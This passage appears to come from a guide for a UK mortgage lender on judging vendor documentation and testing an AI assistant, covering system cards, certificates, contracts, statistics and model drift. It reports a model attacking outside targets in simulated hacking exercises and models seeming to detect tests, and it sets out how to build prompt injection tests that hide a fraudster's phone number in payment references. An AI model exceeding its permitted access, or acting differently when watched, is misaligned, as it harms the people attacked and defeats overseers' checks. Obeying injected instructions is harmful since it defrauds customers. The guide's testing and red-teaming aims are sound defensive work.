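In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, but this result isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's 8.5%. OpenAI averaged over single attempts, whereas Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan's harder, hand-picked attacks presumably explain the difference between 3.1% and 8.5%. The lender should plan around the 8.5% figure, since a fraudster can try more than once.

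The AI Security Institute's result was less favourable to OpenAI. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had affected its behaviour.

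An evaluator's name in a system card doesn't always mean the evaluator endorsed the vendor's conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days' access to a near-final version of Astra. Apollo found little misbehaviour but considered this weak evidence, partly because Astra often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Since OpenAI chose how to present these findings, a careful deployer will also look for the evaluators' own reports.

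#### What rests on the vendor's word

The 53% reduction is the drop from 73 serious flags for Sol to 34 for Astra. OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks and used its own monitor to judge the results. The company cautions that the comparison is better evidence about risk inside OpenAI than about risk to customers. The comparison is even weaker evidence for a lender whose assistant writes no code.

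The statement about filtering personal information matters more, because the lender needs it for its data protection impact assessment. The card doesn't give enough detail to judge how well the filter worked. The lender can record OpenAI's statement and ask for more detail, but it can't verify the answer.

OpenAI also reports that it monitors all customer requests in which Astra uses tools for misaligned behaviour. The lender's assistant uses tools to read account balances, so this monitoring could cover data about the lender's customers. The lender needs to know who can read a flagged conversation and how long OpenAI keeps it.

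Risk ratings are the hardest statements to check, since the vendor usually designs both the scale and the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, made this criticism of Anthropic's latest one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed with most of the company's ratings but wanted to know what result would have crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a higher score is close to the limit. Outside evaluators with deeper access can examine such ratings, as the non-profit METR has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

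### Certificates cover the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. To get a certificate, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor samples the company's records and interviews its staff to check whether it does these things. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

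The standard sets no maximum error rate and no tests that a model must pass. Two vendors could hold identical certificates even if one's model misreads 1% of the lender's charge tables and the other's misreads 10%. The auditor also doesn't need to re-examine every new model before it goes on sale.

A certificate is still useful, because a certified vendor is more likely to have a procedure for handling complaints about harmful answers and someone responsible for it. The lender should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. A certificate for a host's cloud service, for example, doesn't cover how a separate vendor trained the model running on it.

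The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is usually more informative, because the auditor describes the security controls, tests how they worked over a period of months and lists any exceptions. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as keeping their API keys secret. Even if the report is clean, the vendor's controls won't protect the lender if it publishes its key by mistake. Vendors generally provide the report under a confidentiality agreement.

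### Usage policies and change logs

The lender can lose access to the model if it breaches the usage policy. In late 2025, for instance, OpenAI's policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions about credit without human review. The lender's staff already decide every request, but a later plan to approve simple term extensions automatically might break the policy as well as data protection law.

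Change logs are most useful for planned retirements and less reliable for changes around the model, such as changes to its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. Anthropic announced the change, but the product kept its name. A drug company that tested Fable 5 in July could have found it answering many more biology questions in August.

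Safeguards can change which model answers a request. In Anthropic's own applications, an older Opus model usually answers when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request. Anthropic explains that API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. Any deployer that does so should also read the Opus cards and test those models.

### Whether the documents describe the model being served

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a vendor's published tests to the model that customers actually receive. It scored nine vendors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about topics including version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety tests. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 (44.4%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

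| Practice | Vendors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Maintain a public change log | 8 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can fix | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flag safety-related changes in the change log | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot tested in a safety report | 1, in part |
| Tie the usage policy to a model version | 0 |
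| Let an outsider link a served response to the evaluation describing it | 0 |

On whether vendors describe changes in an existing model's behaviour, the paper gives both three and four out of nine.

DeepSeek moved its "deepseek-chat" alias through ten documented releases in 19 months. A deployer that tested the first release and never changed its code would have ended up running something quite different.

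Fixing a snapshot solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offered dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI didn't specify which snapshot had produced the results. Anthropic came closest to closing this gap by stating that it had run its Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even if a vendor names the snapshot, customers have to trust that the same weights, instructions and filters produce the replies they receive.

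A model's name can also mislead readers about whether the model is fixed. Anthropic now uses undated names for some fixed snapshots, and Abraham and Bucknall treat one of these names, "claude-sonnet-4-6", as an alias elsewhere in their paper. The lender should ask the vendor in writing whether the model name in its code can ever point to a different model.

#### Hosts

The study also scored seven hosts on four criteria specific to hosts. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Hosts can store weights less precisely to save memory, which may change some answers. Replicate gave each deployment an identifier calculated from its contents, so a customer could later confirm that it was using exactly what it had tested. This suggests that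 the other hosts could offer something similar.

A model's content filters and retirement date can differ between its vendor and a cloud host. Azure applied content filters by default that OpenAI's own API did not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. A deployer buying through a host therefore needs the host's documents as well as the vendor's.

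#### Whether customers may test at all

Six of the nine vendors had terms that could discourage independent testing. Cohere's explicitly barred use of the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI placed restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, which a cautious lawyer might read as covering benchmarks. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

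The risk to the lender is much smaller, because it isn't building a rival model and checking its own mortgage assistant is a normal part of using the service. The restrictions are more likely to affect an assurance firm that tests several vendors' models and publishes a comparison, or a deployer that also sells AI tools.

#### How far to trust the scores

One person scored all the vendors. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the vendors independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The study measured public disclosure at one point in time. A low score isn't evidence of misconduct, and a large customer may receive information under contract that isn't public. Meta's API was available only by waiting list for part of the study, which made its practices harder to observe. The finding that none of the nine vendors provides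 a verifiable link is firmer than the ranking, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

### What vendors tell their customers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about how they build their models, the models themselves and their use. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, but OpenAI's own score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

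Customers could find plenty of test results, but often too little about the methods to repeat the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters when choosing a model by its scores, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being any better at the lender's work. The companies were also secretive about how people used their models after release, so a deployer can't easily learn what has gone wrong for other customers.

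IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that commercial customers can get more information when a vendor depends on them. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, but OpenAI did better on its policy for keeping and deleting data. Anthropic's current product page does give a default retention period of 30 days for Fable models, with exceptions for eligible customers.

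### Documents required by the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives some deployers a legal route to information. Under Article 53, vendors of general-purpose models must provide documentation to firms that build AI systems on them. It has to cover:

- the model's intended tasks, and the kinds of system it can go into
- its usage policy, release date and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
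- the types, formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the vendor selected it.

The documents must also give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits, although vendors can protect trade secrets. The list doesn't include test results. Vendors must document their evaluations and provide that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to give it to customers.

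These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and vendors have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the EU market. The European Commission has been able to fine vendors since August 2026. Vendors that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also committed to answering justified requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

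A UK firm can rely on Article 53 if it sells its application in the EU, or if it intends people there to use the application's output. Under the Act, such a firm would be a provider rather than a deployer, and would have to meet the Act's requirements for its own product. A lender with only UK customers cannot rely on Article 53. Having a few borrowers who have retired to Spain probably wouldn't change that, since the Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU.

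The lender should ask for the documents anyway. The vendor must already have written them for its European customers, so sending another copy takes almost no effort. The lender would also learn something from a refusal.

### Contract terms worth asking for

The lender can use the contract to fill some of the gaps in the published documents. Its most useful requests are:

- **A fixed snapshot.** The vendor names the version it will serve and gives at least six months' notice before retiring it.
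- **Notice of other changes.** The vendor tells the lender when it changes its filters, hidden instructions or routing, as well as the model.
- **Permission to test.** The lender may test the service and show the results to its auditors, assurers and regulators.
- **Control of data.** The vendor won't train on customer conversations. It also discloses where it stores them, for how long, and who can read them.
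- **Incident reports.** The vendor reports security breaches and serious faults within a fixed time, including faults first found by another customer.
- **Information and audit rights.** The lender and its regulators can obtain records, directly or through an audit shared with other customers.
- **Exit.** The service continues for long enough to test and install a replacement.

The lender can borrow terms for notice of changes from a proposal by Abraham and Bucknall, under which vendors would repeat their evaluations after a large change in capabilities or refusals, update their documents when measured behaviour drifts, and log any change to components such as filters or routers. They intended the proposal for regulators, but the duty to log component changes would also work as a contract clause, because the vendor wouldn't have to decide whether a change was "material", which is open to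 dispute.

A typical buyer won't get most of this by negotiation. Suppose each of the lender's 2 million conversations uses 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 500 of output. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the lender would spend about $120,000 a year, which is too little for a large vendor to rewrite its terms. A ten-person software firm will usually have to accept the standard terms online.

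Compensation is often the hardest point to agree. Standard terms commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the assistant understated an early repayment charge by £1,800 for 100 customers, the lender could owe them £180,000, which is more than the limit. It might have trouble recovering even the capped amount, because vendors usually disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of answers. The lender should budget for compensation itself, or check whether its insurance covers errors by AI.

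Regulated firms have more leverage than their spending alone would give them. The PRA expects banks to secure audit and information rights in important outsourcing contracts, so a supplier that wants banks as customers has to offer those rights. The large cloud companies have standard contract addenda for financial firms, and a lender that already has one may do better to buy the model through that cloud company. It should check that the addendum covers the AI service and the vendor's model, not just storage and computing. Public bodies can gain some of the same leverage by buying together.

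Smaller buyers should concentrate on requests the vendor can easily grant, such as written confirmation that a snapshot is fixed, a place on the mailing list for changes, or permission to share test results with an auditor. If the vendor refuses, the lender can still choose another supplier or limit what the assistant does. For instance, if the vendor won't promise notice of changes to its filters, the lender could keep the assistant away from customers in financial difficulty, who would be harmed most if it unexpectedly refused to answer.

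## Testing the application through the API

The vendor's documents cover how the model performed in other people's tests. To find out how its own assistant handles mortgage questions, the lender has to run the assistant and count the failures. Black-box access to the model is enough for this, but the lender also needs realistic questions, a rule for what counts as a failure, and statistics to work out how much confidence a test with no failures justifies.

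### Turning claims into failures

The lender's first claim is that the assistant gives a wrong account figure less than once in 1,000 times. Two testers could disagree about what "wrong" means. A customer who owes £182,340 might get the reply "about £180,000", or the correct balance of a different loan. The lender therefore writes its rule before anyone sees a result. A reply fails if its figure differs from the record or belongs to another loan or date. A rounded figure passes only if the reply makes clear that it is rounded. The lender also needs to count refusals separately, because otherwise an assistant that declined every question would have a perfect score.

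| Claim | What counts as a failure | How the lender tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one wrong account figure in 1,000 | A figure that differs from the record, or belongs to another loan or date | Sampled questions, with software comparing each reply to the record |
| No access to other customers' records | Any data from another account reaching the assistant | Scripted requests for other accounts |
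| No power to move money, change an account or submit a form | Any such action going through | Scripted attempts with the assistant's own permissions |
| Similar error rates for customers at risk | A gap wider than the margin set in advance | Extra conversations from each group |
| Staff available when the model isn't | A customer missing a mortgage deadline | A rehearsal with the model disconnected |

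The second and third claims don't involve averages, so the lender tests them by replacing the model with a short script. The script sends every harmful request the engineers can think of, such as requests to see another customer's balance, make a payment or submit a form. The lender's own software should reject them all. If it does, that is better evidence than thousands of ordinary conversations, in which the model may never have made a harmful request.

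For every subject, the lender also counts a reply as a serious failure if it could cost a customer £100 or more, reveals another person's data or sends someone to a fraudster.

### Collecting the test cases

The lender needs a random sample of real customer questions to estimate how often the assistant fails. It also needs a separate set of deliberately hard cases, which is better for finding faults.

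Before launch there are no conversations with the assistant to sample, so the lender can draw on call-centre transcripts and secure messages, removing the names and changing the questions to refer to invented accounts. It should pick the questions at random from across a full year. Staff who choose "typical" questions tend to choose clear ones, whereas real customers misspell things, ask two questions at once and paste in parts of letters. People write differently to a chatbot than to a member of staff, so after a small launch the lender should start sampling conversations with the assistant.

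The hard cases come from complaints, past mistakes and staff who know where the products are confusing. For example, a customer's fixed rate might end tomorrow, or two joint borrowers might have separated and want different things. If the assistant fails 40 of 500 such cases, the lender has 40 failures to investigate. But 8% is a poor estimate of the failure rate across the 2 million conversations a year, because customers rarely ask such difficult questions.

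Developers will adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes the test cases they can see, so a high score on those cases partly reflects the adjusting. The lender should keep part of the random sample away from the developers until the final run. If the developers fix failures found in that run, the next final run needs a fresh sample.

### Running the whole assistant

Connecting a model to a company's data, processes and systems adds places where something can go wrong, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains. (The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, or IMDA.) Suppose the model reads a table of early repayment charges correctly 99% of the time, but the lender's search attaches the wrong table to 4% of questions. Testing the model alone would find a 1% error rate, but customers would get a wrong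 charge about 5% of the time.

The lender tests a full copy of the assistant, with the same instructions, documents, tools, filters and login, and reaches the model through the same host, but uses invented accounts. Customers usually ask more than one question, so a second model can play the customer, using a brief such as "owes £180,000, wants to leave the fixed rate in March, has never heard of an early repayment charge". Simulated customers are often more patient and articulate than real ones, so staff should compare some of these conversations with real transcripts.

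The same question can get different answers on different runs, because the model chooses each word partly at random. Some APIs offer settings that reduce this variation. But Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models with such settings still don't offer fully repeatable output. A case that fails one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time, but ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing the failure. The lender should repeat the cases where one bad answer would do serious harm. Asking 1,000 different questions gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than asking 100 questions ten times each.

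Each test run needs a record of the date, the model's snapshot, the version of the instructions, the filter settings and the documents available to the search. Without this record, nobody can later tell which version of the assistant passed.

### Attacking the assistant

Ordinary customers rarely try to break the assistant, so a random sample contains few attacks. The lender has to write its own.

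A prompt injection test combines something an attacker wants, a place to hide the instruction and a wording. In the earlier example, the attacker wanted the assistant to give out a fraudster's phone number and hid the instruction in a payment reference. It could also be hidden in the name chosen by an outside payer, in a supplier's product document or in an email that the customer pastes into the chat. With 50 wordings in each of these four places, the lender has 200 cases. Running each case 15 times gives 3,000 attempts.

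An attempt succeeds if the fake number appears on the customer's screen. Software can search for it, so nobody has to judge whether the assistant obeyed. Testers should separately log attempts in which the model produced the number but the lender's filter removed it. These attempts matter because an attacker who suspects a filter might ask for the number in words, which a filter looking for digits would miss.

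The same overall success rate can reflect different weaknesses. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 1%. If two attacks succeeded on all 15 runs, the lender has two specific weaknesses to fix, and the other 198 attacks never worked. If 30 different attacks succeeded once each, then 15% of the attacks worked at least once in 15 runs. The lender should therefore report both the rate per attempt and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once. It also has to check that the customer still got an answer to the original question, since an assistant that ignores everything would be hard to hijack but useless.

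Red-teaming is a freer search for weaknesses. The lender might give five skilled testers a week to try whatever they like. One might find that the assistant declines to recommend a mortgage but will explain what "a sensible person" in the customer's position would choose, which may well be regulated advice. The testers then list the methods that worked, with the harm each could cause and the skill and number of tries it needed. The lender can't calculate a failure rate from this list, because the testers chose attacks they thought likely to succeed. An empty list means little unless the lender reports who tried, for how long and with what access.

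Every successful attack goes into the planned set so that the lender can check its repairs. Testers then need to try new wordings, because a repair that stops one sentence may not stop a paraphrase.

### Grading the replies

Software can check account figures, but it can't easily tell whether a reply left out a cost the customer needed to know about. A person who spends three minutes checking each conversation would need 150 hours to check 3,000. Many deployers instead use an AI grader, a model that receives the conversation, the correct facts and the rule for what counts as a failure. Michaelov and colleagues cite research finding that automatic scoring methods, including AI graders, are brittle and make systematic errors. They add that human graders have biases too.

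The lender can measure the grader's errors and correct for them. Two members of staff grade a batch of replies independently, settle their disagreements and compare their verdicts with the grader's. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. In this example, sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 98%, and the grader flags 3% of the 3,000 conversations for misleading omissions. The correction is:

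true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%

The grader flagged 90 conversations. About 34 conversations were real failures, and the grader caught 31 of them. The other 59 flags, nearly two-thirds of the total, were false alarms. There were so many because nearly 3,000 replies were acceptable and the grader wrongly flagged 2% of them.

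This estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If specificity were 97% instead of 98%, false alarms alone would explain all the flags and the estimated failure rate would be zero. If it were 99%, the estimate would be 2.2%. Measuring specificity on 400 acceptable replies leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, a range that includes both 97% and 99%.

When failures are rare, it is usually better for people to read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. The staff would read 90 flagged conversations and find about 31 real failures. If they also read 600 of the 2,910 unflagged ones and found no failures, they could be fairly confident that the grader had missed no more than about 15. The failure rate in the test would then be between roughly 1.0% and 1.5%. The reading would take perhaps 35 hours.

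### How much a clean result proves

The lender now runs 3,000 independent conversations from the sample that developers haven't seen, and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare fault may not have come up. If the assistant failed in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, its chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. With a higher failure rate, a clean run would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large test with no failures, this bound is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations.

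In 2 million conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 serious failures. The real number may be far lower, but this test can't show that. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of not appearing in it.

If one of the 3,000 conversations fails, the observed failure rate is only 0.03%, but the upper bound rises to 0.16% and the lender can no longer claim a rate below 0.1%. Supporting that claim would have taken about 4,700 conversations with one failure, or 6,300 with two. The lender also has to fix the number of conversations in advance, because a team that keeps adding more until the bound drops below its target will sometimes pass by luck.

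Model fees are a small part of the cost of testing. At the prices and conversation lengths in the contract example, 3,000 conversations cost about $180 and 30,000 cost about $1,800. If none of the 30,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate drops to 0.01%. Finding that many genuinely different questions and grading the replies is much harder than paying the fees.

#### Conversations that resemble each other

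The 3/*n* rule assumes that each conversation is a separate piece of evidence. Testers often save time by writing 300 templates, such as "What would it cost to leave my fixed rate in March?", and producing ten variants of each by changing the month or the wording. If the assistant handles one variant well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so the lender learns less from these 3,000 conversations than it would from 3,000 unrelated ones.

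A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *r* is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With ten variants and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 811 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 0.37%.

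| Assumed correlation | Effective number of conversations | 95% upper bound | Failures that a clean result still allows in 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 3,800 |
| 0.3 | 811 | 0.37% | 7,400 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 20,000 |

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The lender has to use an estimate from earlier tests that did produce failures, or cautiously assume that it has only 300 independent pieces of evidence. Repeated runs of one question need the same correction.

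#### Small groups of customers

A random sample also contains few people from small groups. In the earlier example, 5% of conversations were with customers who wrote in limited English, and the assistant misled them 8% of the time. Only about 150 of the 3,000 test conversations would come from this group, and 12 failures among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 13%. If the lender samples 1,500 conversations from the group, the range narrows to about 7% to 9%. It must then weight the group's results at 5%, their real share of conversations, when it calculates the overall rate.

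### What testing programmes have found

Deployers have published little about tests of this kind. The largest organised attempt is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025. It matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, based in Singapore and eight other places. The Foundation said the pilot covered ten industries, and stressed that the testers examined the real application instead of the underlying model.

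The pilot found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board. The pilot's main report, the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), also lists greater automation of technical testing among the requests it records. The two are compatible because an AI grader saves a great deal of time, but only after people have measured how often it is wrong.

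The pilot's purpose was to learn from practitioners' experience what to test and how. It doesn't give deployers a typical failure rate to compare with their own, and its 17 applications differed too much in purpose to produce a useful one.

Its lessons went into a draft testing guide, which covered hallucination (false statements presented as fact), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. IMDA published the first full version, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), as voluntary guidelines after consultation with more than 60 companies. The draft's four risks are a reasonable starting list for the lender, but they don't cover two of the lender's five claims, on at-risk groups and on outages.

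The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has tested a customer service chatbot that, like the lender's assistant, answers from retrieved documents. In the AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* (2025), the two companies involved reported testing for sensitivities about religion, royalty, politics and race as well as the usual risks. They concluded that a deployer can't copy filters from one setting to another. The lender has the same problem, because a general-purpose filter is unlikely to recognise "I'd fix for five years if I were you" as regulated advice.

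Deployers also need a way to tell whether a testing firm is competent. The pilot report lists accreditation as another request, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes AI TAP, a planned scheme to recognise testers with proven technical skills.

#### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA runs a pilot called AI Live Testing for financial firms that are almost ready to launch an AI system. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, explains that the FCA examines the system as the firm deploys it, including human oversight and the controls on inputs and outputs, and not the model in isolation. Towers, who heads the regulator's data science unit, argues that the risks of AI "can only ever be understood" in a specific use. That is right for an error such as a mislabelled table of charges, but too strong for model-level hazards, which someone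 has to examine in the model itself.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases. First, firms discuss the system and its risks with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. The FCA and Advai then assess whether the firms' plans for testing and monitoring address those risks. Finally, firms run the system with real customers, and both sides evaluate the findings. Firms do the testing themselves and must have done some before they apply.

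Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Retail Banker International (2026) reported that they tested for roughly six months. The FCA (2026) then chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Scottish Widows is in both groups. The second group's projects include credit score information for consumers and payments by AI agents.

As of December 2026, AI Live Testing has shown that a regulator and firms can organise trials like these, but it has not yet shown how well the systems performed. The FCA now expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, rather than by the end of 2026 as originally planned. Some lessons are already available in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, which draws partly on AI Live Testing for its examples of good and poor practice. According to LawFuel's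 *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) highlights a warning that bears directly on users of closed models.

A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* lists the transparency of third-party models among the concerns firms raised in response to the proposal, before the pilot began. AI Live Testing can help a firm choose better tests, but its terms do not require vendors to disclose more.

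The Royal Statistical Society supported the proposal but warned that organisations might treat taking part as approval, despite any disclaimers. The FCA's terms exclude auditing and technical certification. A lender that completed the programme could publish what its tests found, but it couldn't truthfully claim that the FCA had approved its assistant.

### Whether closed models can be tested reliably at all

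Michaelov and colleagues raise the more basic objection that closed models are generally unsuitable for scientific research that evaluates or compares models, and that reliable evaluation is possible "only in principle". They give three reasons, which affect the lender to very different degrees.

The most serious objection is that a model can change while keeping its name. Michaelov and colleagues note that on one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A vendor could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time and giving trustworthy assurances that it does both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no vendor that did all this. The objection applies fully to the lender, which can ask for a fixed version but can't verify that it is getting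 one. The consequences are milder for the lender, though, because its result only needs to hold until it next tests the assistant, whereas a scientist wants a finding that others can reproduce years later.

Their second reason is that outsiders can't separate the language model from the hidden instructions, filters and other software around it. This matters a great deal to a researcher studying the model, but much less to the lender, whose customers use the whole combination. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate closed models as complete commercial products if the version problem were solved, though without learning why a product behaves as it does. Because the lender's results describe the whole combination, it can't assume that the mortgage assistant's failure rate would carry over to a savings assistant built on the same model.

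The third concerns missing information. A closed model usually returns only text, without the probabilities it gave to other possible answers, so the lender can't tell whether the assistant was nearly certain of the right charge or almost gave the wrong one. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this, because its stated confidence may not match those probabilities. The lender can recover a little of the information by repeating questions, but otherwise has to wait for actual failures, which is partly why it needs thousands of conversations.

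Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for what they call existence proofs. If the assistant gives out a fraudster's number once, the lender knows that it can happen. If testing finds no failures, the lender has only an upper bound on the failure rate, which may stop applying when the vendor changes something.

They advise using an open-weight model where possible. The lender could then keep an exact copy of the model it had tested, which would solve the version problem. It would have to run the model itself or pay someone to do so, and, as they also point out, it would still need relevant questions and good grading. Their argument is strong against a claim such as "this model is accurate about mortgages", but it only slightly weakens a claim about the failure rate of one assistant, in a named version and over a stated period.

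### What a passed test supports

A passed test supports a claim about the failure rate of the version tested, on inputs like those sampled. The lender could report that version 14 of its assistant had no serious failures that the graders detected in 3,000 independent conversations based on a year of customer enquiries. It could add, with 95% confidence, that this version's serious failure rate in such conversations was below about 0.1%. If its graders catch only 90% of serious failures, the bound rises to about 0.11%. A change to the instructions, filters, documents or model creates a different version, and the lender then has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

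The condition that people most easily forget is "inputs like those sampled". *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025), a review of methods that mostly need only black-box access, describes a technique that shows why it matters. The lender could use it to pass its riskiest questions to staff. The technique gives each of 999 past questions a risk score and sets the cut-off at the 950th lowest. If the next question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only 50 of those places are above the cut-off, so the chance that the question goes to staff is at most 5%. The lender can plan its staffing around that figure even if the scores are poor guides to risk. If a different kind of customer starts using the assistant, the calculation no longer holds.

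An application's failure rate can change when its mix of users changes. Suppose an assistant fails seriously in 0.05% of ordinary conversations and 1% of conversations with people struggling to pay. If 3% of customers are struggling, the overall rate is about 0.08%, which is below 0.1%. If interest rates then rise sharply and 15% are struggling, the rate becomes about 0.19%, although neither the assistant nor the model has changed. A random sample is also unlikely to include very rare inputs that trigger failures, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in normal use.

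The lender can publish a separate rate for each customer group alongside the average. If the mix of customers changes, it can then recalculate the average without running the test again.

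## Checking that the model has not changed

The lender's test results apply to one version of its assistant, and the vendor and host can change their parts of the assistant without the lender knowing.

### Why test results lapse

If the lender's code uses a model alias, its customers get a new model when the vendor points the alias at a newer snapshot. Using a fixed snapshot prevents this, but other things can still change.

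Errors in routing, which determines the model or server that handles each request, can make replies worse. In 2025 routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Anthropic hadn't released a new model or changed its API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults behind the poor replies went undetected for weeks.

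Vendors also alter their safeguards and hidden instructions (system prompts). On the social network X, Grok ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed a faulty update for one and rogue employees for the others (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

Some suppliers compress models to save money, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The average effect is often small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that 8-bit compression lowered Llama 3 70B's score on a general knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%. The average can stay steady even when the answers to a few mortgage questions have changed.

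Retiring a model doesn't always produce an error message. In January 2026 the host Together AI redirected requests for an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with 14 billion parameters. Together AI announced this in its change log, but a customer who hadn't read it would have seen the same code keep working.

### How far behaviour can move under one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed completely within two months. In 20-turn conversations, another AI model played a trusting user, who was sometimes drawn to conspiracy theories or showing early signs of mania. A grader recorded harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

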